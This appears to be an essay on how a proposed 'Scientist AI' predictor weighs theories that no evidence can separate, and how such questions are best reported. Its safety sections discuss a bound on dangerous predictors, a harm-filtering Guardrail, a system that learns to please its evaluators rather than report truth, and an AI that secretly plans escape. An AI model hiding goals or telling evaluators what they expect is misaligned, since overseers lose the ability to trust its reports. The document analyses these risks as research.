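If the system assigns weights to programs, each theory can have its own weight, but no one can work out those weights from the system's forecasts because the theories predict the same observations. If it assigns probabilities to sentences instead, anyone can ask it for the probability of "many-worlds is true."

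Ordinary language models are instead pretrained to predict the next words in human text, so a pretrained model's completion of "The correct interpretation of quantum mechanics is" reflects what people write. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 35.7 percent of 1,675 respondents chose Copenhagen and 11 percent chose many-worlds, which came behind both "other" and "no opinion". A model that reproduced those shares would favour Copenhagen over many-worlds by about 3 to 1. That would be a good forecast of survey answers, which the next survey could test.

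### How the Scientist AI design works

Bengio's group designed Scientist AI to report what is probably true instead of what people would say. In the 2026 paper, they start by rewriting the training data. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the website made this claim, not whether it is true. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

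A component called the Explainer then proposes latent statements that could account for each of these records. Whenever somebody has claimed x, the proposed statements must include "x is true". If a physicist wrote that many-worlds is correct, training therefore makes the predictor assign a probability to "many-worlds is correct", even if no user ever asks about it.

Behind the statements are *causal models*, programs that specify how each variable depends on other variables and on chance. Every causal model starts with some positive probability, and the prior exponentially favours shorter ones. Let P₀ be the prior and D the dataset. The correct answer to "how probable is y, given x?" is then the posterior

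P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Training minimises an objective that is never negative, and is zero only if the predictor gives exactly the posterior probability for every query. Bengio and colleagues leave constructing such an objective to future designs, and require only that the posterior be its unique minimum.

The design also covers statements that nobody can observe, such as what an agent intends or believes. Bengio and colleagues accept that one can usually do no better than infer a probability for these. They ask that the dataset eventually contain all the information about the causal models that observable facts could provide. Even a dataset that meets this requirement cannot show which of two models is true if both predict the same observations.

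### One minimum for each prior

The minimum is unique only for a given prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper when they say that each query has a unique correct probability "according to the world model". Two teams that choose different description languages have different priors and so different targets.

The 2026 paper contains a simple pair of causal models that no data can distinguish. In one, an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds, and in the other, the causation runs in the opposite direction. An experiment to separate them would have to change one number without changing the other, but anything that changes an object's mass, such as adding sand to a bag, changes both.

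The first model divides by the conversion factor, and the second multiplies by it. Suppose one team's language uses 20 more bits to encode division than multiplication, another team's language does the reverse, and everything else about the two models takes the same number of bits. If the teams treat the models as rivals and the data have eliminated all others, the first team's posterior gives a probability of 0.999999 that pounds cause kilograms, and the second team's gives the same probability that kilograms cause pounds.

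Each predictor can reach zero loss on its own team's objective. If the loss is the squared difference between the predictor's answer and the posterior, its loss on the other team's objective is then almost 1. More computing power doesn't make the predictors agree, because it brings each one closer to its own target. More data doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the targets.

Nobody needs to know whether the causal arrow runs from kilograms to pounds or from pounds to kilograms. The framework treats each causal model as a statement that certain equations hold, so both models can be true. Bengio and colleagues explain that duplicates like these appear because the framework doesn't yet handle logical constraints directly. A later version could merge them.

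Merging many-worlds with Bohmian mechanics would be much harder to justify, because they differ on whether other branches contain people. With the invented lengths used earlier, a team that builds wavefunctions into its language favours many-worlds by 2^40 to 1, and a team that builds in particles favours Bohmian mechanics by the same ratio. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, makes a similar point, arguing that many-worlds and Copenhagen make the same predictions apart from one bizarre experiment, "quantum suicide", and that the choice between them roughly amounts to whether one thinks mathematical or human language is more fundamental. The Scientist AI's statements can be in mathematical language, human language or computer code, so its designers would have to decide how many bits a term takes in each.

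### When the classifier returns "True"

Bengio and colleagues describe a *confidence classifier*, which returns True if a probability is close enough to 1, False if it is close enough to 0, and Unknown otherwise. The table applies it, with cut-offs at 0.99 and 0.01, to two equivalent theories that together hold all the remaining probability.

| How much shorter the first theory is | Probability of the first theory | Verdict on the first theory |
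|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.5 | Unknown |
| 3 bits | 0.889 | Unknown |
| 6 bits | 0.985 | Unknown |
| 7 bits | 0.992 | True |
| 20 bits | 0.999999 | True |

Seven bits is less than one character of ordinary text, so even a small difference in how two teams encode their theories can lead the AI to answer confidently.

A reasoner that started with even odds between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin is fair" would also assign 0.999999 to the first theory after seeing twenty heads in a row. Those 20 bits are evidence, and a single tail would rule the theory out. The system outputs the same number when it compares the equivalent theories, even though no observation could change their relative probabilities.

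The paper includes a safeguard against overconfidence, called *epistemic caution*. A failure occurs when the predictor is much more confident than the posterior, for instance when the predictor's answer is above 0.99 and the posterior is below 0.98. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming that the predictor converges to the posterior. The safeguard addresses errors in approximating the posterior, so a predictor that returns 0.999999 when the posterior is 0.999999 is behaving as intended.

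The same applies to their remark that thresholds are determinate. They point out that even when y is unobservable, "the posterior probability of y is below 0.9" is a mathematical claim that the data make true or false. This is correct once someone has fixed the prior. If y is "many-worlds is true", the claim is false for the team that built in wavefunctions and true for the team that built in particles. The teams don't contradict each other, because each is talking about its own posterior, but a user who reads either answer as a finding about the universe will be misled.

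Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and never on the answers' possible effects. They say that an honest posterior can still be mistaken if the prior is bad. They also guarantee accuracy only for claims that are determinately true or false, and treat "red is the best colour" only as something that somebody said. Treating "many-worlds is true" the same way would require a view like Reichenbach's, on which equivalent theories don't really disagree.

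Developers can't correct these answers through feedback either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train a system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. In one example, a system learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is correct, the system may learn to predict the engineer's opinion, which will be wrong about bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that training based only on behaviour cannot rule this out, and says the result covers the Scientist AI. A system that had learned to predict its evaluators might favour Copenhagen because most of them did.

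Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. By that definition, both teams' predictors answer honestly when they give opposite verdicts on many-worlds. They also prove that a capable enough system's honest answers are true if the system is in a position to guess correctly, but greater capability never puts it in that position when the theories are equivalent.

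### How a real system's odds could drift

So far we have assumed that each predictor matches its posterior exactly. A real predictor only approximates its posterior, and its errors can change the odds between theories that predict the same observations, even though evidence can't.

Limited computing power is one source of error. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that it makes a system underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions take a lot of computation. They regard this as useful because it leads the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of the equations of quantum physics. But it introduces a bias between equivalent theories. Suppose a system calculates Bohmian predictions by following every particle, and its approximations lower the estimated log-likelihood of Bohmian mechanics by an average of 0.1 bits per observation. After 400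 observations, many-worlds will have gained 40 bits over Bohmian mechanics. The exact likelihood ratio is still 1, so the whole shift comes from calculation error, although it looks like learning from the data.

The system could also fail to find one of the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where the explorer may never visit some peaks. They would partly remedy this by giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. That would cover the well-known interpretations, but not equivalent theories that nobody has thought of yet.

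Human testimony is a less obvious source of drift. The design assumes that the truth of a claim helps explain why people make it, which is sensible for claims about chemistry. But suppose the predictor assumes that physicists are twice as likely to endorse many-worlds if it is true as they are if Bohmian mechanics is true, and vice versa. In the Nature survey, about 165 people favoured many-worlds and 77 favoured Bohmian mechanics. If the predictor treated these as independent endorsements, it would shift the odds by a factor of 2^88 towards many-worlds.

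That would be a mistake if the theories really are equivalent. Physicists' words are observations too, so both theories give them the same probability, and no number of endorsements should favor one theory over the other. The predictor would have to learn that its general rule about experts fails for questions on which the experts have no evidence.

### What the safety argument claims

The main purpose of the 2026 paper is to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, with a filter on its answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that

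probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor that protects users of a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 people. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). (The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figures are only illustrative.)

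Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training doesn't reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. The formal version of this condition uses symmetry. If a predictor's forecast can influence which of two future events occurs, and the prior treats the events exactly alike, then swapping them must make no difference to training. Training therefore can't favour a predictor for bringing about one rather than the other. If the prior doesn't treat the events alike, the condition doesn't apply to that swap, and they acknowledge that it "provides neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior".

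This kind of neutrality does not constrain the odds between equivalent theories. The swaps are allowed to rearrange only the future, and the paper lists the causal models among the things they must not change. A prior can satisfy the condition whether it favours many-worlds by a million to one or favours Bohmian mechanics.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. The paper leaves open, as a separate question, whether that posterior recognises the relevant hazards. It also excludes the case where somebody engineers the prior so that the posterior itself leads to harm. A simple way to engineer a prior would be to choose a language that gives one favoured theory a one-bit name, as L' did for T2.

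These exclusions are reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals arising in training, and the dependence on the description language doesn't refute it. But the paper also calls a prior based on description length "broad and epistemically neutral". The prior is neutral in the sense that nobody selects theories for the consequences of believing them, but among theories that predict the same observations it favors some over others, and no data can correct that preference.

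### Harms that anyone could observe and harms that nobody could

The design's filter, the Guardrail, estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a harm compared with withholding it. For many harms, this estimate doesn't depend on how weight is divided between equivalent theories. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of a laboratory fire from 1 to 3 percent. Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both give these probabilities, so any weighted average of the two theories gives them too. The Guardrail therefore makes the same decision under description languages that differ only in how they divide weight between the two theories.

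This stops working with the two drug models from earlier, one where the drug does nothing and one where it saves half the patients and kills the rest. A 20-bit difference in their description lengths has no effect on the probability that a treated patient dies, but it almost completely determines the probability that the drug caused the death.

| Event | No-effect model 20 bits shorter | Save-and-kill model 20 bits shorter |
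|---|---|---|
| A treated patient dies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The drug kills a patient who would have lived without it | 0.0000005 | 0.4999995 |

The Guardrail works well in this case if its designers define the harm as the patient's death. Death is equally likely with and without the drug, so giving the drug adds no risk in either language. If they define the harm as killing someone who would otherwise have lived, its result depends on the language.

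For a more serious example, suppose a user asks whether running a certain program would cause suffering. Two theories predict the same output and the same result for every measurement anyone could make of the hardware, but on the first theory computations of this type feel pain, and on the second only living tissue can. If the program did suffer, it might know, but its reports would be the same on both theories. If one description language favors the first theory by 20 bits and another favors the second by as much, the probability of suffering is 0.999999 in one language and 0.000001 in the other. A filter that blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm would block the program under the first language and permit it under the second, and no later discovery would reveal which decision was wrong.

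Hypotheses about an AI's intentions can make different predictions, although Bengio and colleagues list intentions as unobservable, alongside thoughts and beliefs. An AI that secretly plans to escape would behave differently from a harmless one in at least some situations, so the two hypotheses aren't equivalent, though investigators may find it hard to create those situations. A plan that would never affect behaviour under any circumstances couldn't lead to observable harm.

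The description language can still affect predictions of observable harms until there is decisive evidence. Suppose two theories explain all past data about a reactor equally well, but only one implies that it will explode at full power. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that an AI in this position should average over both theories rather than commit to one. If the theories are equally long, the average gives a 50 percent chance of an explosion, which is high enough to rule out running the reactor at full power. If the reassuring theory is 20 bits shorter, the average gives a chance of about one in a million, which is almost the same as believing that theory outright. In this case, though, engineers can look for a safe test on which the theories disagree, such as a run at low power.

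### When hidden variables can be translated

Two predictors may make the same forecasts using different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one system's hidden variable must be translatable into another's. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developers and the system use the same variables.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by a hidden variable. A hidden variable is a *mediator* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, and it is *redundant* if one can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A hidden variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. One can estimate it from either of two distant regions of the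 gas, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in one region are nearly independent of those in the other.

They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can calculate it from Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's mediator, so anything Alice can calculate from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must be contained in that mediator. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each is trivially a mediator, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can calculate her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

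The result is robust to small errors. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority is only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

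In the kilogram and pound example, with two accurate scales, mass in either unit is an approximate natural latent, so each team can translate the other's numbers. In the spin measurement, suppose a detector and a notebook both record the result. The result "up" is then a natural latent, and one can calculate it from either a many-worlds branch or a Bohmian starting position. The exact starting position isn't a natural latent, because neither record shows where in the upper half of the wave the atom began.

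The theorem can't guarantee a translation for the claims on which equivalent theories differ. People can calculate a redundant variable from observations, and equivalent theories assign the same probabilities to all observations, so these theories must agree about every exact natural latent. Absolute velocity, exact Bohmian paths and the computer behind a perfect simulation all fail the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell add that natural latents don't always exist, even for ordinary variables.

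Some evidence suggests that different neural networks tend to develop similar internal concepts. If so, two separately built predictors might agree about many-worlds. But that agreement could result from similar training methods, so it would not be evidence that many-worlds is true.

### Whether current models' probabilities are consistent

A system that reasons through hidden causes should at least agree with itself. If X depends on a hidden variable z, its probabilities should satisfy the law of total probability:

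P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X | z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X | z₂) + …

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether current language models obey this law without special training. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model is told how often each source has been right, and has to infer whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Together these give an overall probability of closure of 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which should match the direct answer. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

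Other items involved machinery faults, chains of linked claims, and the effects of interventions. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between each direct answer and the answer implied by the parts. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He asked some questions in three wordings, which let him separate persistent inconsistency from noise caused by the wording.

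| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

(The last two columns are root-mean-square figures from a smaller set of questions, so they can exceed the average gap.)

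The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Persistent inconsistency was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It mostly varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it. Models that wrote longer reasoning weren't more consistent. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, and the estimates of persistent inconsistency come from only 83 cases, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

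Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This makes inconsistency a useful warning sign when nobody knows the right answer. On one item, two models confused observing a condition with imposing it. DeepSeek gave a probability of 0.6735 for what would happen if someone imposed slow charging on a set of batteries. That was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and the correct answer was 0.605.

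The test would not check how a predictor divides probability between equivalent theories. If z₁ and z₂ are equivalent, P(X | z₁) and P(X | z₂) are the same for every observable X, so the law holds for any values of P(z₁) and P(z₂) that add up to 1. A predictor that gives many-worlds a probability of 0.999999 and one that gives it 0.000001 would both get perfect scores. Potash kept only items in which the hidden variable changes the probability of X by at least 10 percentage points, because this kind of test needs such a difference.

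There seems to be no published test of how stable language models' credences in quantum interpretations are under rewording. Potash's three wordings differed only in how the question opened, such as "How likely is it that" instead of "What is the probability that". A test for dependence on language would also have to vary how it describes the theories, for example by presenting the same two interpretations once in terms of waves and once in terms of particles. If a model's answer changed, its credence would depend on the description. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might only be repeating the balance of opinion in its training text.

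## Ways of reporting a question that evidence cannot settle

Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.99 to the claim that either A1 or A2 is true. The two theories predict the same observations, so A1's share of that 0.99 depends on the description language. In the language the reasoner normally uses, the share is 0.8. Across all the languages the reasoner thinks reasonable, it ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. If somebody asks whether A1 is true, the reasoner could give any of these answers.

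| Kind of report | Answer to "Is A1 true?" |
|---|---|
| A single number | 0.792 |
| A number with its language | 0.792 in this language; others give different numbers |
| A range | Between 0.0495 and 0.9405 |
| The class weight | 0.99 that A1 or A2 is true; which of them is undetermined |
| No answer | (silence) |

A single number is the easiest form of report to use, but it is also easy to misread, more so than the other forms. A weather forecaster might also give a probability of 0.792, and we can check that by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast, but we can't count how often theories like A1 turn out to be true.

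Naming the language is more honest, but the user still can't tell whether another language would give 0.79 or 0.06. The range shows this, but without an explanation it looks like a poll's margin of error, which a larger sample would shrink.

Giving no answer omits the 0.99, the only part of the answer that came from data. It is also ambiguous. In the Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" when it estimates that answering would raise the risk of harm too much. If it used the same symbol for undetermined questions, a user who asked about many-worlds might think the answer was withheld because it was dangerous.

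### Where the range comes from

The method behind such ranges comes from economics, where many models often fit the same data. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into two parts. The first part assigns probabilities to the equivalence classes, here the A class and its rival B, and data can revise it. The second part divides each class's probability among its members, and they call it "unrevisable" because data can't change that division. They keep a single prior for the classes and allow every possible division within them.

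They prove that the lowest possible probability of a claim is the total weight of the classes in which every theory makes the claim true, and that the highest is the total weight of the classes in which at least one theory does. No class consists of A1 alone, so the lowest probability of A1 is 0. The A class contains A1, so the highest is 0.99.

| Claim | Any division within the class | A1's share between 0.05 and 0.95 |
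|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A1 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.0495 to 0.9405 |
| A1 or B | 0.01 to 1 | 0.0595 to 0.9505 |

Somebody has to decide which languages count before reporting the narrower ranges in the last column. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that using a single prior and allowing every possible prior can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they propose a method between the two.

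Giacomini and Kitagawa also measure how much of a result's apparent precision comes from the unrevisable prior. Suppose a 90 percent interval for some effect is 2 points wide under one prior, but must be 8 points wide to hold at least 90 percent of the probability under every prior in the set. Choosing the single prior narrowed the interval by three quarters (1 − 2/8). They applied their methods to a standard model of monetary policy and found that when the model assumed only the signs of certain effects, the usual Bayesian results depended largely on the unrevisable prior.

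*Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the same check to the effects of a sudden change in oil supply. The two kinds of interval are similar there, so an economist can report the ordinary one without worrying much about the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest publishing both kinds, and they take no position on whether a rational person should have one prior or many.

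In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen reached the same range for A1 while defending agnosticism. Critics had said that a Bayesian can't remain agnostic about quarks, because any positive probability can rise as evidence comes in. He replied that a low probability is already an opinion. A thorough agnostic's credence in a hypothesis is an interval from 0 to the probability of its consequences. One consequence of A1 is that either A1 or A2 is true, so the agnostic's interval for A1 runs from 0 to 0.99. When the class had a probability of only 0.5, the interval ran from 0 to 0.5, so evidence can raise the upper end while the lower end stays at 0.

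### The case for a single number

People who have to act need to compare their options, and a range can leave the options unranked. This is the philosopher Adam Elga's main argument against ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. He grants that ranges are attractive, and says that even someone with unlimited computing power would seem wrong to have a very precise degree of belief that God exists.

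Elga's argument uses two bets on a claim H. The first wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if H is true, and the second reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone who assigns H a single probability will find at least one of the bets favourable. But if the probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, each bet is unfavourable somewhere in the range, so a person offered them one after the other might refuse both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not established his case.

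Whoever is right, nobody could settle a bet on A1 against A2, because the two theories predict the same observations. Elga's argument therefore matters for equivalent theories only when the stakes are also unobservable, as when an action may cause suffering that nobody can detect.

Another argument for ranking equivalent theories uses the hypothesis, made famous by Bertrand Russell in 1921, that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils, old newspapers and false memories. No future observation will count against this hypothesis. If we refuse to rank theories that no future evidence can separate, it seems we must leave open whether yesterday happened.

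A simplicity prior counts against the five-minute hypothesis, though less than one might expect. A program that calculates history from the Big Bang and adds that only events after a certain date were real could be much shorter than one that writes out the whole state of the world five minutes ago. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or roughly 10^15 periods of five minutes, so specifying the date takes about 50 bits, which makes each particular date very improbable. But the probabilities add up, as they did for Newton's drift velocities, and all the dates together are as probable as a complete past if the code uses equally short markers for "complete" and "cut short".

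There are better reasons to believe that yesterday happened, and they don't depend on the description language. Ordinary history implies that people made observations yesterday, and the five-minute hypothesis implies that they didn't. They therefore disagree about possible observations, like the theories about the vanishing spaceship, although nobody can go back to check. According to all the laws we have tested, each state of the world develops from an earlier one, and applying those laws to six minutes ago is ordinary induction. Anyone who accepted the five-minute hypothesis would also have to discard nearly all the records that support them. This won't convince a determined sceptic, but it shows that someone can call the choice between A1 and A2 undetermined without saying the same about yesterday.

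### The case for "undetermined"

The answer 0.792 is the product of 0.99, which reflects the data, and 0.8, which reflects the description language. With the same data and another reasonable description language, the answer could have been 0.0495.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that rational credence should not depend on irrelevant differences in how a situation is presented, and that sets of probabilities meet this requirement better than single ones. One of his test cases is van Fraassen's puzzle about a box factory. Suppose we know only that the boxes are cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long. The probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over edge lengths, 1/4 if we spread it over the areas of the faces, and 1/8 if we spread it over volumes. Measuring a few hundred cubes would soon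 make the starting probabilities unimportant, but no observation can change the relative probability of A1 and A2, so it depends entirely on the starting probabilities.

Readers are also likely to mistake the number for a finding. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, warns about this in research that infers hidden mechanisms from indirect measurements. When the measurements can't identify the mechanism, a single interval or uncertainty score suggests that the researchers only need more data or better estimates. Similarly, a reader who sees that A1 has a probability of 0.792 might pay for another experiment to raise it to 0.95.

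Statisticians already have a version of the class-weight report. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on quantities that the data can identify. This gives a posterior for the whole set of values that fit the data, without assigning weights to individual values in the set.

We don't have to call every theory in an equivalence class "undetermined." Suppose we take A1 and add undetectable goblins that push the particles around exactly as the laws require. The new theory belongs to the same equivalence class as A1. But if the goblins make it hundreds of bits longer in every language of a family stated in advance, the ranking passes the robustness test from earlier. We can then rank the goblin theory last in a report, as long as we explain that the ranking rests on simplicity and not on data.

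### Objections to ranges

A wide range of probabilities can prevent people from learning. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Someone with no other information gives "all green" the whole interval from 0 to 1, then draws marbles, putting each one back. Each green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. But Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and every probability between them is the updated value of another probability in the interval, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1 even after four billion green marbles in a row.

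This is a serious objection to starting with such an interval when evidence could settle the question. An interval from 0.01 to 0.99 would work much better, since ten green marbles would raise its lower end above 0.9999999. Bradley similarly finds that many kinds of imprecise credence avoid the problem. For A1 and A2, a range that never narrows is correct, because they predict the same observations. Giacomini and Kitagawa let the prior vary only within classes, so data can still raise the probability of the A class from 0.5 to 0.99.

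Ranges can also widen as people learn. When the A class had a probability of 0.5, A1's range was 0.025 to 0.475. Now that the class has a probability of 0.99, the range is about twice as wide. It widened because the data have almost eliminated B, under which A1 was definitely false, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the question that data can't answer.

A stranger kind of widening, called *dilation*, happens whatever one learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses it as a problem for the standard method, which updates every probability in the set separately. Suppose your probability for some claim C runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and a friend who knows whether C is true tosses a fair coin out of your sight. The friend then tells you either that the coin landed heads if C is true and tails if not, or the reverse. Your probability of heads was exactly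 0.5 before the message, but after either message it runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

Observable events can't dilate in this way when C is the claim that A1 is true and A2 is false. If they could, you could find out which theory was true by looking at the coin after the friend had spoken, so the theories wouldn't be equivalent. Equivalent theories give heads the same probability after any possible message, so heads has a single probability however wide the range for A1 is.

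The hardest objection is that the choice of languages seems arbitrary, yet it determines whether A1's share starts at 0.05 or 0.04. Rinard points out that the ends of an interval look as arbitrary as a single number. Sterkenburg says a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and the same is true of a list of permitted languages. If the list includes rigged languages like L', which gave a chosen theory a one-bit name, the range runs from almost 0 to 0.99. Including them avoids the need to choose a list, but every theory in the class, including the one with goblins, then gets the same range.

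Rinard suggests reading an interval as only ruling out the numbers outside it, implying nothing about those inside. Several intervals can then be accurate at once, with some more specific than others. This reading makes the endpoints less misleading, though somebody still has to decide which numbers to rule out.

The objection weakens the label "undetermined" less than it weakens the range. We need the whole family of languages to calculate the ends of the range, but only two defensible languages that rank A1 and A2 differently to show that their order depends on the language. People may disagree about which languages are defensible, but that is easier to argue about than the difference between 0.05 and 0.04.

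### A decision that ignores the range and one that depends on it

A company owns a satellite worth $100 million and could protect it completely with shielding that costs $3 million. Without shielding, the chance of losing it is 2 percent if A1 or A2 is true and 30 percent if B is true. The overall chance of loss is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0228

The expected loss is $2.28 million, so the company should not buy the shielding. If the A class had a probability of only 0.9, the expected loss would be $4.8 million and the company should buy it. A1's share of the class's probability doesn't affect the choice, because both theories in the class lead to the same decision.

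Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, find something similar for central banks. Many models can fit the same economic history but disagree about the separate shocks that produced it. They show that if a bank plans to set interest rates through a series of moves the public doesn't expect, its best plan depends on what the model implies about the policy shock, so the bank doesn't need to identify the other shocks.

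A1 implies that running the computer program described earlier causes suffering, and A2 and B imply that it doesn't. Suppose the suffering would be as bad as losing 100 units of money, and the owner could pay 60 units to redesign the program so that it doesn't suffer according to any of the theories. Redesigning has the lower expected cost if A1's probability is above 0.6, which is inside the range.

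The table compares four methods. *Regret* is how much more an option costs than the better option would at the same probability of A1.

| Method | Run it as it is | Redesign it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if A1's share is 0.8 | 79.2 | 60 | Redesign |
| Expected cost if A1's share is 0.5 | 49.5 | 60 | Run |
| Worst expected cost in the range | 94.05 | 60 | Redesign |
| Worst regret in the range | 34.05 | 55.05 | Run |

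Kitagawa and Martinalli use versions of the last two methods when a range of models is consistent with the data. The two methods disagree here, so a range doesn't always lead to a decision either. In a doctoral thesis, Bradley reached largely negative conclusions about several such rules, because decisions under this much uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

The owner needs to know that the choice depends on whether A1's probability is above 0.6, and that no study will ever show whether it is. Reporting a single probability would hide this, because the choice would then depend on the description language. Once the owner knows the threshold, the remaining question is how much to spend on avoiding suffering that may not exist, which people can debate openly. A less expensive redesign could also make the uncertainty irrelevant. If it cost only 4 units, it would be the better option even at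 the bottom of the range, where the expected suffering is 4.95 units.

### Missing data and unanswerable questions in AI systems

An AI system that follows this advice has to distinguish undetermined questions from questions it merely lacks the data to answer. Machine learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into randomness in the outcome and ignorance that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to show that this division is incomplete. A hidden bit is either 0 or 1. All the training data come from one setting, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. In another setting, the label always equals the bit. More training data does not help predict that label, but a single observation from the other setting reveals it. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can remove from ignorance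 that requires a different kind of data.

The standard measure of ignorance that Young examines is how much information a hidden variable carries about an outcome to be predicted. If the hidden variable is which of several equivalent theories is true, that amount is zero for every outcome, because the theories make the same predictions. A system could therefore have no ignorance by this measure and still be unable to tell which theory is true.

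Several recent benchmarks test whether AI systems notice when the evidence doesn't determine an answer. In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) give a model the rules for 128 possible miniature languages and three translated words, which rule out all but 16 of the languages. They then ask two questions about the same evidence. In one example, the model should translate "helu" as "fox", because all 16 languages do. It should decline to give the word order, because eight of the languages put the subject of a sentence first and the other eight put the verb first.

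The main tests used small open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had to respond without writing out any reasoning. Those that followed the required format answered about equally often whether or not the evidence settled the question. None got all eight linked questions right in any of the 192 groups. A model with 235 billion parameters got all eight right in 11 groups when it could write out its reasoning and in none when it couldn't. These results may not hold for the strongest current models.

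Other benchmarks test the same skill on more practical tasks. *CausalDS* (2026) scores data-analysis agents on whether they decline to estimate a causal effect that their data can't identify. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) includes pairs of failed AI agent runs whose visible records are identical, although the failures began in different places. It counts any single diagnosis of these runs as unsupported, even one that happens to be right.

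In all three benchmarks, further evidence (another translated word, an experiment or a more detailed log) could supply the missing answer. For an underspecified question, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts a request for clarification as a proper way to abstain. But if someone asks whether many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics is true, a request for more data would be a mistake, and a benchmark for undetermined questions would have to mark it as wrong.

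*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to the range report. It trains several small add-ons for one language model and treats their outputs as a set of probability distributions. The system commits to one answer only if no distribution in the set ranks another higher, and otherwise returns all the answers it has not ruled out. If the set gave A1 and A2 the ranges above, the system would drop B, whose probability is 0.01 in every distribution, and return A1 and A2.

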